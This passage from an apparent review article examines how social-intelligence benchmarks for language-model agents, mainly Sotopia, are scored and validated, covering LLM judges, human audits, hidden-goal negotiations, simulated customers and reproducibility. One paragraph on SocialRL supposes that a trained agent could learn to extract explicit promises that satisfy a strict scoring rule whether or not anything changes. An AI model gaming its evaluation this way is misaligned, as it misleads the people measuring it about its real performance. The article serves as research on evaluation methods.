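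Researchers can reduce the risk by using different models for training and testing. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet provided the rewards and GPT-4o judged the results. This separation protects against quirks of the training judge, but not against preferences that the two models share. When candidate replies get nearly equal goal scores, the differences could be noise, so the method ignores them and rewards the agent for following its stated strategy. The trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.65 on Sotopia-hard.

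### What SocialRL's human audit covers

Wang and colleagues had three people rate 100 dialogues and compared their average ratings with the automatic scores. The correlation was 0.930 for goal achievement and 0.946 for relationship change. It was 0.816 for the process scores, which they checked on 497 individual turns.

These correlations are much higher than the 0.71 for the goal score in 2023, but the judging may have been easier. SocialRL's yes-or-no goal instructions require a quotation in which the other character confirms success, and people and models are more likely to agree on whether one exists than on whether a partial success deserves a 5 or a 7.

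The paper doesn't specify which agents produced the 100 dialogues, so the audit can't show whether the judge overrates trained agents. If the sample mixed strong and weak agents, the obvious differences between them would raise the correlation. A correlation also doesn't reveal whether the judge's scores are higher than the human scores overall, so a direct test would compare the judge's average with the human average, separately for trained and untrained agents. The paper also gives no figure for agreement among the three raters.

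A strict scoring rule can also be easy to exploit. In one of SocialRL's examples, Ethan has to speed up a board game without offending his slow friend Benjamin. When the untrained agent plays Ethan, he is polite and Benjamin sets himself a one-minute limit, but Ethan scores 0 on his goal because he didn't propose anything. When the trained agent plays Ethan, Benjamin invites the others to call a timer if he stalls again. Ethan suggests setting one, they agree on ninety seconds, and Ethan scores 1. Benjamin plays faster in both conversations. The trained agent did take more initiative, which was part of its goal, but an agent could also learn to collect explicit promises whether or not they change anything.

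### Tests with people

None of these four training methods has been tested in live conversation with people. In each case, models played the partners and people only read the results:

| Source | Partners in the tests | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| *SOTOPIA-π* | GPT-3.5 | Rated 28 episodes per model |
| Yu and colleagues | Five models | Rated 28 conversations per method, and the utterances in 20 episodes |
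| Wang and colleagues | Four models | Rated 100 dialogues |
| *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs* | GPT-4o and other models | Chose the best strategy and reply from three models in 50 situations |

Human raters can catch a judge's mistakes, but their ratings can't show how a person would have responded to the agent. A model partner may accept 77 words per turn and agree to a plan that a person would reject. This limitation matters especially for SocialRL, because Wang and colleagues name the same four models as opponents in training and testing. Yu and colleagues list conversations between people and trained agents as future work. Such a study could reuse the design of Zhou and colleagues' 2023 experiment with human players, with a trained agent in place of GPT-4.

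## Whether the agents work out each other's hidden goals

A high goal score doesn't show that an agent understood its partner. Suppose the seller of the antique chair says that the buyer seems to love it and lowers the price to $80, the buyer's private target. The seller may have worked out the target from the buyer's offers, or it may be a model that tends to give in and say something kind. The transcript and the buyer's goal score would be the same either way.

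Sotopia hides goals partly to test whether agents can infer them, but none of its seven scores measures this directly. The closest is the knowledge score, on which GPT-4's ratings agreed poorly with people's. Researchers have since varied what the agents can see, to find out how much the hidden information matters. They have also built negotiations in which the researchers know both sides' preferences exactly and can check the agents' beliefs against them.

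### Removing the hidden information

Many artificial dialogues come from a single model that writes both parts, like a playwright. The first version of the code for Park and colleagues' simulated town worked in roughly this way, according to *Is this the real life?*. To see what difference it makes, that paper compares three ways of running Sotopia's tasks:

- *Script:* one model sees both characters' profiles and goals and writes the whole conversation at once.
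- *Full knowledge:* two agents take turns, but each can see the other's goal and secret.
- *Separate agents:* two agents take turns and neither sees the other's goal, as in ordinary Sotopia.

The researchers ran 450 episodes per setting with each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. GPT-4 gave the goal scores:

| Model | Separate agents | Full knowledge | Script |
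|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

Both models did worse when they couldn't see the partner's goal. But a model that writes the whole script also controls both characters, so it never has to persuade anyone. The middle column helps separate these two advantages. For GPT-3.5, seeing the goals accounts for 0.50 of the 1.49 points between separate agents and scripts, and control over both characters presumably explains most of the rest. For Mixtral, seeing the goals accounts for 0.81 of the 0.91 points. The paper attributes the gap mainly to hidden information, which fits Mixtral much better than GPT-3.5.

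The prompts printed in the paper slightly complicate the comparison. With full knowledge, each agent is still wrongly told that nobody else can see its goal, so it knows its partner's goal but doesn't know that the partner can see its own. The sample prompt for separate agents leaves out the partner's goal but includes his secret, although the characters are strangers. If the researchers used these prompts throughout, the middle column shows only the effect of seeing goals.

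How much full knowledge helped also depended on the task. Agents with full knowledge did about as well as the scripts at finding a mutual friend, but still did much worse at bargaining over second-hand goods. This makes sense because two people who can see both lists of friends only have to compare them, while a buyer who knows that the seller wants $90 still has to get the seller to accept less.

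One of the friend-finding tasks shows how a script can skip the search for a mutual friend. Donovan and Benjamin meet at a party, each with a list of five friends, and only Jacob is on both lists. In the script, Donovan makes small talk and then asks whether Benjamin knows Jacob, though nothing in the conversation gave him a reason to pick Jacob over the other four. Across all such tasks, the shared name first came up, on average, 13% of the way through the scripts and 39% of the way through the conversations between separate agents. In a 20-turn conversation, that would be around turn 3 and turn 8.

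In the bargaining tasks, 94% of scripts ended in a sale, compared with 30% of conversations between separate agents, who tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely. Leaving can be reasonable if, for example, the buyer aims to pay $80 and the seller aims to get $90. The experiment had no human players, so it doesn't show which figure is closer to how often people would reach a deal. But a simulation in which almost every negotiation succeeds would mislead anyone who used it to study bargaining.

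### What an agent learns from scripts

The researchers tested whether the high-scoring scripts would make good training data. They had GPT-3.5 write 1,252 scripts for new scenarios, split them into single turns, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to produce each character's next line from that character's own goal and the conversation so far. When the fine-tuned model played the characters as separate agents, its goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, and the share of bargaining conversations that ended in a sale rose from 30% to 93%.

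This is probably because the model learned to accept offers, not to negotiate. A script's writer knows both targets and can steer both characters toward a price, so in the text one character makes an offer and the other soon accepts it. A model trained on the text is given only one of the two goals, so it can learn that characters accept offers but not how the writer chose the price. Two such agents will nearly always reach a deal, whether or not either has found out anything about the other's limit.

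The friend-finding tasks support this explanation, because agreeableness doesn't help there and the goal score hardly improved. In a published example, the fine-tuned model playing Donovan copies the characters in the scripts by asking about one friend by name. But it can't see Benjamin's list, so it asks about Chris, then Demetrius, and fails.

Fine-tuning made the agents' conversations more natural but did not make the agents better at finding out what they needed to know. Their turns shrank to about 15 words, and human annotators no longer showed a statistically significant preference for the scripts. The paper recommends that researchers use a standard form, called a simulation card, to declare what each agent could see.

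GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. But the problem with the training data would remain with any model, because even well-written conversations can't teach an agent to use facts it won't have. *SOTOPIA-π* avoided this problem by training on conversations between two separate GPT-4 agents.

### Negotiations with a known best deal

It is easier to check whether agents understand each other in tasks where better understanding leads to a measurably better result. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 40 such negotiations for *Mind or Message?* and judged each deal against the Pareto frontier, the set of deals in which no agent can do better without another doing worse.

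For example, an employer and a job candidate have to agree on whether the candidate gets an extra week of holiday and when the job starts. The candidate gets 70 points for the extra holiday and 30 for starting in two months. The employer gets 30 points for giving no extra holiday and 70 if the candidate starts now. Meeting halfway on an issue gives each side half its points for that issue.

| Deal | Candidate | Employer | Total |
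|---|---|---|---|
| Extra week, start now | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Extra week, start in two months | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| No extra week, start now | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Half a week, start in one month | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| No extra week, start in two months | 30 | 30 | 60 |

A deal is Pareto efficient if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such deals. The first three deals in the table are on the frontier. The fourth, which splits everything evenly, wastes 40 of the 140 available points, or 29%, and both sides would prefer the first. To find the first deal on purpose, the two sides have to discover that they care about different things.

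In Li and colleagues' negotiations, the two sides settle five issues with five possible outcomes each, so a program can score all 3,125 possible deals. Two of the issues allow a trade like the one above. On a third, the two sides want opposite outcomes and care equally, and a fourth matters little to either. On the fifth, both want the same outcome and need only discover that they agree. Each agent sees how many points an outcome is worth to itself but not to its partner, and should refuse any deal worth less than a set minimum.

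Models from two families played every scenario four times. They swapped roles, and Li and colleagues told them either to be truthful about their priorities or that they were free to mislead. Of the 160 negotiations, 96.2% ended in agreement, after about six turns on average. Li and colleagues compared these deals with a random choice from all the deals that both sides would have accepted:

| Measure | Agents | Random acceptable deal |
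|---|---|---|
| Deals on the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Available joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Deals with the best outcome on the shared-interest issue | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The 0.7% is one deal out of 154. The frontier is a very strict standard because a deal that misses the best outcome on the shared-interest issue can't be on it, however good the other terms are. About three-quarters of the deals failed for that reason alone.

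The joint value lost is more informative because it shows how close a deal came to the best possible one. The agents did beat random deals from the same scenario by 3.7 points (95% interval 2.4 to 5.1), but that is only about 15% of the value that a random acceptable deal loses. On the shared-interest issue they did no better than chance. Dishonesty doesn't explain much of this, since the agents lost 19.5% of the value when told to be truthful and 21.6% when free to mislead, a difference that could be due to chance.

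### Changing only the reader's own stake

Li and colleagues then gave a model a finished transcript and one side's points, and asked it what the other side wanted. It correctly named the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess among five issues. It recognised the shared-interest issue in 36.9% of cases, and its estimates of the other side's minimum were off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale.

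In one probe, Li and colleagues had the model read the transcript as an outsider with a stake of its own. The outsider's points either matched those of the partner it was asked about or were inverted. The partner's words and offers were identical in both versions, so a reader who relied only on them would give the same answer both times. Instead, the model correctly named the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time with matching points and 51.6% with inverted ones, a difference of 15.0 percentage points (95% interval, 10.9 to 19.1).

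The model had evidently attributed its own preferences to its partner to some extent, which psychologists call projection. Projection is a sensible way to make a first guess about a stranger when there is little else to go on. But it can make a model appear to have inferred its partner's preferences when the two merely have similar ones. This matters for Sotopia, where the two characters in a friend-finding task have the same goal. Li and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for pairs with similar and with opposed preferences.

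Other changes had less effect. Rewriting the partner's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points, and describing the partner as senior or junior didn't change it.

Li and colleagues conclude that agents follow the conversation better than they understand the partner's mind, but the finding they cite is weak support for this. When the model was asked what its partner believed about the top priority of the model's own side, its answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. A single model answered all 2,880 probes, so it was predicting how the same model would read the same transcript. High agreement would be likely even if the model had no special grasp of the conversation.

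Li and colleagues don't name the reader or the models that negotiated, so it's unclear how close they were to the best available in 2026. The projection effect appeared with both model families and in both roles, at between 13.8 and 17.5 points, so it doesn't depend on which family wrote the messages. It could still be specific to the one reader. The tasks are also much tidier than Sotopia's, where nobody has assigned points to sharing a blanket or staying friends, so the value the campers waste can't be calculated. The results show that a fluent, friendly transcript can hide a poor deal, but not how often this happens in Sotopia.

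### People miss shared interests too

People are also bad at working out each other's hidden goals. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that many negotiators failed to realise that their interests on an issue were completely compatible, and settled for worse deals as a result. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments that document the same failure. An agent that makes this mistake may therefore simulate a person fairly well, even if it negotiates poorly.

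People seem to make this mistake less often, though. The teaching article *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017) reports a simulation with eight issues, two of them compatible, in which 39% of human pairs missed the shared preference on at least one of the two. The average miss rate per compatible issue was therefore between 19.5%, if those pairs each missed only one, and 39%, if they all missed both. Li and colleagues' agents missed their single compatible issue in 76.6% of deals, two to four times as often. The two tasks differ in many ways, so the exact ratio means little, but the agents' failure rate is too high to excuse on the grounds that people make the same mistake.

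Models may also differ from people in whether an outside position helps them spot shared interests. *They saw a negotiation* found that human observers with no side to support were more likely than the negotiators to detect compatible interests. In Li and colleagues' test, the outside reader recognised the shared interest 35.0% of the time, no better than the 36.9% for a reader in the negotiator's place. The two studies aren't closely comparable, because Li and colleagues' outside reader also had a stake, and the same model answered in both roles.

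A better reply is that partial understanding still counts as understanding. The reader identified the partner's top priority more than twice as often as random guessing would. It couldn't have done so by assuming that the partner shared its own top priority, because Li and colleagues gave the two sides different top priorities in every scenario. The correct answers must have come largely from what the partner said and offered. Some may have required only remembering a direct statement, since the agents were told to be truthful in half the negotiations, but people also usually learn what others want by being told.

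There is only weak evidence that understanding the partner better also leads to better deals. Li and colleagues split the deals by how accurately the reader had described the partner. The half with more accurate descriptions got the best outcome on the shared-interest issue 26.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the other half. With 77 deals in each half, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

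### Knowing what the partner wants without using it

Work with larger models suggests that inferring a partner's preferences is often not the main difficulty. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which two copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model, negotiated the sale of a car. They had ten terms to settle, including the price, colour and warranty. The buyer, the seller, both or neither received a ranked summary of the other's preferences, with 100 negotiations for each condition. The paper also repeats the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

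The models' written reasoning showed that they took in this information. Even agents without the summary identified the partner's priorities more often than chance. But information about the buyer didn't help the seller. On a scale where 0 means no better than walking away and 1 is the ideal deal, the informed seller's average fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain is too large for that. The sellers apparently used what they knew to please the buyer, without asking for much in return. By contrast, Thompson and Hastie found that human negotiators who learned the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned them late.

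The information did help the two sides jointly. When both agents had it, their average distance from the Pareto frontier fell from 0.084 to 0.053, which fits Sotopia's finding that agents scored higher with full knowledge. Results did not improve further when each agent wrote down what it would give and ask for before every offer.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in haggling over a single price. The opponent was a program with a hidden price limit, degree of urgency and bargaining stance. A language model put the program's moves into words but did not choose them. This design removes a problem throughout Sotopia, where a good result may be due to an obliging partner.

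GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, closed about half of the possible deals, and the other models closed almost all of them. The others captured between 52% and 69% of the money between the two sides' limits, so the number of deals is a poor measure of how well they bargained. After each round, the agents also reported what they believed about the opponent. No leading model's beliefs were more accurate after ten rounds than at the start, and some became less accurate.

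Zhang and colleagues then gave some agents the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the opponent's hidden traits. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and a near-optimal strategy calculated by computer. In another version, they told the agent the hidden traits themselves, and Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the calculated strategy. It could evidently use facts about its opponent but not probabilities. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either kind of help. Hidden information is therefore an obstacle for at least one strong model, while a weak one may do badly even when nothing is hidden.

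*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports the most favourable result. In its experiments, a buyer who knows whether demand for a product is high or low negotiates a quantity and a total payment with a seller who doesn't know. The three strongest models tested, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, always reached agreement and captured 98.9% of the possible joint profit. The weakest three captured 91.0%, and in 19.2% of their negotiations one side accepted a contract that would lose it money, which never happened with the strongest three.

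This task requires much less insight than Li and colleagues' negotiations, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. The prompts disclosed the profit formulas, the costs and the two possible levels of demand. The joint profit depends only on the quantity, and the payment only divides it. At the prices in the main experiment, the best quantity is the average demand, which the buyer knows, so the buyer can find the efficient quantity without learning anything about the seller. In Li and colleagues' negotiations, neither side has enough information to find an efficient deal alone.

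Sotopia's own tasks fall between these two. On the similar problems that Kang and colleagues used, GPT-6 Astra and its partner agreed on a workable plan far more often than GPT-4o and its partner. Stronger models evidently get more of the necessary facts shared, at least when the partner has no reason to withhold them.

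## Whether simulated partners behave like people

In most of the tests described so far, a language model played the partner, so a score predicts success with people only if that model responds as people would. Suppose the buyer of the antique chair keeps repeating its target of $80 until the seller gives in. This works with a model that rarely refuses, but fails with a person who would rather keep the chair. A second buyer might do better with that person by asking why the chair is for sale, but the question would gain nothing from a model that volunteers the answer anyway.

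A partner that is easier for some agents than for others, as with these two buyers, can put the agents in the wrong order. Researchers use these benchmarks mostly to compare models and training methods, so this is a more serious problem than a partner that is equally easy for every agent, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The same distinction applies to a judge's bias.

### People in place of simulated customers

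*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of this kind, used τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent helps a customer change a flight booking or return a purchase. (Xuhui Zhou is the first author of both this study and Sotopia.) The customer, normally played by a language model, has a goal that the agent can't see. The agent can look up and change database records within the company's rules. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the right state and whether the customer got the information they requested.

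In the study, 451 people in the United States played the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. Then 31 models played the customer with the same agent and tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, at most 77.8%.

The transcripts suggest why. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The person playing the customer types "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later says they aren't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gives the name and postcode in full sentences and immediately says it doesn't remember the order number. The person needs eight turns, while GPT-4o needs three. In another task, the agent pulls up the wrong booking. The person replies "Wrong reservation"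 twice, while GPT-4o apologises and suggests something else the agent could do.

Word counts show similar differences across all the tasks. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and changed its approach or request in 19.1%, compared with 8.4% for people. The evidence on pushback is weaker because the researchers counted accusing or frustrated words in all turns, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

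### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues combine their measurements into the User-Sim Index, or USI, which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 describe behaviour, and each averages several counts like those above. If M is the model's figure for a count and H is the human one, then

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For polite expressions, GPT-4o's 49.0% and people's 15.3% give 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48.

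The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how much the agent's success rates with the model differ from its success rates with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty, take the absolute difference between the two rates in each group, and average the results, giving larger groups more weight. If the agent does 10 points better with the model on easy tasks and 10 points worse on hard ones, the ECE is 0.10, even though the two differences may cancel out in the overall success rate.

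Eval measures how closely the model's answers to a survey about the agent match people's answers. The table shows results for people and four of the simulators. The human scores come from comparing groups of participants with each other, so they show how much agreement is reasonable to expect.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-3.1-Pro | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 44.1 | 30.8 |
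| D2: giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 67.1 | 50.8 |
| D3: clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 48.9 | 56.8 |
| D4: reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 45.3 | 80.0 |
| 100 × (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 86.0 |
| Eval: survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 67.4 |
| **USI** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **61.7** | **62.0** |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest USI of the 31 simulators. Differences in style accounted for 42% of its gap with people, differences in survey answers for 23%, and differences in the agent's success rates for 4%.

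A low USI therefore doesn't always mean a simulator gives misleading success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a USI of only 60.3, but its ECE was 0.081, the same as people's. ECE is the index's most direct evidence of how an agent will do with people, although it makes up only a sixth of the index. Some simulators did badly on ECE too, including GPT-5.1 at 0.172 and GPT-3.5 at 0.339.

More capable models were not reliably better simulators. The USI rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but fell from 74.7 for Gemini-2.0-Flash to 61.7 for the much stronger Gemini-3.1-Pro. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, at 69.5. *What Persona Are We Missing?* (2026) reports that in a different simulation task, likeness to people first rose with model size and then fell. It attributes this partly to people's habit of saving mental effort, which large models don't share.

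Asking a model to act more like a person didn't solve the problem either. In a trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. The share of its turns containing polite expressions fell from 44% to 28%, but its rate of expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. Its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

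### From customer service to Sotopia

A helpful customer makes the agent's work easier because both want the problem solved. Sotopia's partners have their own goals, which often conflict with the agent's. An overly cooperative partner might give in too early or reveal its target price, as the phone seller did. But models don't always give in. When two GPT-3.5 agents bargained without seeing each other's goals, only 30% of the conversations ended in a sale. The customer-service results therefore give good reason to doubt that Sotopia's partners are realistic, but they don't establish that its scores are too high.

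Two results hint that goals are easier to reach with simulated partners than with people. On hard tasks, GPT-4's goal score was 4.85 with human partners in 2023 and 5.92 with GPT-3.5 as its partner in *SOTOPIA-π*. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks probably differed.

The human customers were also acting, with no air purifier to return and no money at stake. The researchers used GPT-5 to find and discard conversations in which a participant had played the role poorly. This probably removed careless work, but it may also have removed some of the least patient people, so real customers could differ from the simulators even more than these participants did. Sotopia's human players had assigned roles too, so neither study shows how people behave when they have a real stake in the outcome.

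Another limitation is that people talked only to GPT-5.2. The researchers repeated part of the simulation with Gemini-3.1-Pro as the agent and found that five simulators ranked in a similar order, but they didn't collect new human conversations. The study therefore shows that simulators can inflate one agent's success rate, but it doesn't show that they rank agents in the wrong order. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check the ranking. For Sotopia, this would mean having several models play the same tasks with people and with model partners.

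### Which people the partner resembles

A simulator can also resemble some people more than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play customers in 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, on which the agent had succeeded in 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 of five runs with a simulated customer, so the agent's average success rate with the simulator was 50% by design.

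The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants overall, but 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The average success rate with simulated customers was close to the rate for the first group but more than ten points too high for the second.

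The simulator was sometimes too hard. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with them. Selection probably explains some of the improvement on the hardest tasks, since an agent can fail five runs in a row by bad luck. Even so, subtracting a fixed number of points from the simulated results wouldn't make them match the human ones.

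### The assigned character and the underlying model

Sotopia varies its partners by giving them different characters. This helps only if a model behaves differently as Samuel, the impulsive software developer, than as Mia, the head teacher who loves routine. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, tested how much such characters matter in a simulated social network. They took 43 characters from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and gave each a display name, a short biography and some sample posts. They then varied which of five open models played each character and counted the comments on that character's posts.

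When four models shared a network, the choice of model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post and the choice of character explained 5.6%. With two models, the figures were 10.2% and 8.6%. The same character received 23% fewer comments per post when Magistral-Small played it than when gpt-oss-20b did, with all other assignments unchanged.

The underlying model was also easy to recognise from the writing. A simple classifier identified which of the five models had written a text 92% of the time (chance is 20%) and which of the 43 characters the model was playing 33% of the time (chance is 2.3%). The characters clearly affected the writing, but Roytburg and Ippolito found that the closest match to each combination of model and character was the same model playing a different character 92% of the time.

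Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Silicon Society Cookbook* from 595 simulation runs. The underlying model affected the outcome more than any of the other six design choices they varied, which included the number of agents and who followed whom.

Neither study used Sotopia. Roytburg and Ippolito didn't compare their results with human behaviour, and Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues compared only the writing, by testing whether a classifier could tell simulated discussions from real ones. The underlying model had the most influence on that measure too. Popularity on a network also differs from behaviour in a private conversation, and Moltbook's characters are themselves AI agents. The results still suggest that 40 characters played by one model vary much less than 40 people do. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-5.5's score on Sotopia-hard ranged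 from 6.95 to 8.77 depending on which model played its partner. Using several models as partners would help, but they could still share habits that people don't have. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies of the question found that simulated people varied less than real ones.

### Training more human partners

Researchers have tried to close the gap through training. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, argue that a numerical score is a poor teacher of social behaviour because it doesn't explain what went wrong. Their model, DITTO, is a version of Qwen with 8 billion parameters. It learns in four steps:

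1. DITTO produces a reply or plays a conversation.
2. A judge scores the result and writes a criticism of it.
3. DITTO tries again with the criticism in its prompt.
4. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, compares the scores of all the attempts and makes the better ones more likely.

DITTO learns from the improved attempts, so it doesn't need the criticism after training. Its average score on ten tasks rose from 0.533 to 0.726, above GPT-5.4's 0.663. On Sotopia, its score rose from 0.277 to 0.470, while training with scores alone reached 0.423. Training with scores alone also made the model worse at keeping secrets, a problem DITTO largely avoided.

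The Sotopia result is weak evidence that DITTO acts more like a person, because most of Sotopia's dimensions reward success. In one training example, DITTO plays a seller who wants at least $17.30 from a buyer who can't pay that much. The judge criticises it for not finding a deal structure that would reach the price, but a human seller might have said no. Training on such feedback may well produce a better negotiator, but always finding a clever compromise is no more realistic than always giving in.

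Some other tasks are more relevant. In one, the model writes a message as a user of an AI assistant would, and DITTO scored 0.930 compared with 0.575 for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5-nano judged nearly all the tasks and also wrote the feedback for training, so DITTO may have learned to produce what GPT-5-nano rates highly. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether agents do equally well with DITTO and with people.

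That test matters because earlier models trained to imitate people did badly on τ-bench. The agent had a lower success rate with each of the four specialised simulators that Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried than with people, and the simulators' USI ranged from 46.9 to 67.2. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent instead of playing the customer. The researchers conclude that the success rates were lower because these models followed the task's instructions poorly, not because they were realistic.

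Human writing is another source of training data. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on real social media posts. A classifier could distinguish the original model's discussions from human ones with 99.99% accuracy, which fell to 95.3% for the trained model. The trained model's agents also changed their opinions nearly four times as often as the original model's, but the study had no human rate for comparison, so it is unclear which was more realistic.

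### The dispute over simulating people

These difficulties are part of a wider argument about whether language models can stand in for people in research. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which language-model agents interact, including Sotopia. Social scientists have long used simpler simulations, in which agents follow a few fixed rules, and critics have long complained that researchers rarely check these against reality. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make this problem worse, because nobody can fully trace why a model gave a particular answer, and the answer can change from run to run. The model may also have been trained on accounts of a famous experiment, so that it repeats the published result while appearing to react to the situation.

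An earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), sorted the studies by the kind of evidence they relied on. Twelve mainly used the judgment of people or language models, 14 pointed out that their results resembled well-known social patterns, and 12 compared their results with human data. Some studies used more than one kind. One person classified the studies, so the counts are approximate.

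Larooij and Törnberg propose three minimum requirements for validating a simulation. The evidence should concern what the simulation is meant to explain, come from human data or experiments registered in advance, and hold up over repeated runs. The simulation has to be accurate enough for its purpose, but not completely realistic. By this standard, a Sotopia partner could use too many polite phrases, as long as agents scored as they would with people. The human ratings of Sotopia's transcripts don't test whether agents would score the same with people, because those ratings are a check on the judge, not the partner.

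Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are more optimistic. They cite a test on 70 experiments with representative American samples, in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the experiments' effects, after adjustment for measurement error. In another study, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to a model. The models predicted participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did.

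Anthis and colleagues acknowledge five problems: too little variety, inaccurate portrayals of particular groups, a tendency to please, humanlike answers produced in unhumanlike ways, and failure in unfamiliar situations. To illustrate the first, they describe a game in which players receive the number of points they ask for, from 11 to 20, plus 20 more if they ask for exactly one less than their opponent. Models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. The paper considers all five problems solvable and suggests giving models richer information about each person and training them on social science data.

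The successes they cite have limited relevance to Sotopia, because predicting a survey answer or an average effect is easier than holding a conversation. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, tested this difference on 30 classic social experiments. They first asked models which way a change, such as a new penalty, would shift people's behaviour. They then had the models play the participants and checked whether the effect appeared. The best model scored 0.847 for matching the direction of the human results when predicting them and 0.453 when playing the participants.

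Zheng and colleagues give an example of how a model can understand a situation and still not act as people would. Suppose that people cooperate only when they think it will benefit them, and that a change in the rules raises the share who think so from a quarter to three quarters. Human cooperation then rises by 50 percentage points. A model with the same beliefs, but trained to be so agreeable that it always cooperates, shows no change. Similarly, a Sotopia partner might understand that an offer is bad and still accept it.

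The two camps disagree more about the future of simulations than about their current uses. Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for now mainly for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities matters more than avoiding false positives. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) also accepts them if researchers limit their claims to what they have validated. Using Sotopia to choose which of several models to test with people would fit both recommendations, but concluding that one of those models handles people better would require running that test.

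## Whether results can be reproduced and compared

Anyone who uses Sotopia to choose which models to test with people needs to know whether another team would get the same ranking. To repeat a score, a second team would have to use the same:

- agent model, in the same version;
- partner, and the same side of the conversation for the tested agent;
- judge, in the same version and with the same scoring instructions;
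- prompts, including how much of the conversation each agent can see;
- temperature;
- tasks;
- number of runs.

Even then the scores would differ slightly, because the agents' wording is partly random. In practice, papers that report Sotopia scores differ on most of these points. The table compares the original study with two later studies of training: *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, which introduced AMPO, and the work of Yu and colleagues.

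| Setting | Zhou and colleagues | AMPO | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | GPT-4, June 2023 version | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Partner in the main results | Each of the four tested models | A copy of the agent, or GPT-4o | GPT-4o, or the cloned model |
| Full set | 450 tasks | 450 tasks, each run twice with GPT-4o | 90 scenarios with 2 pairs of characters each |
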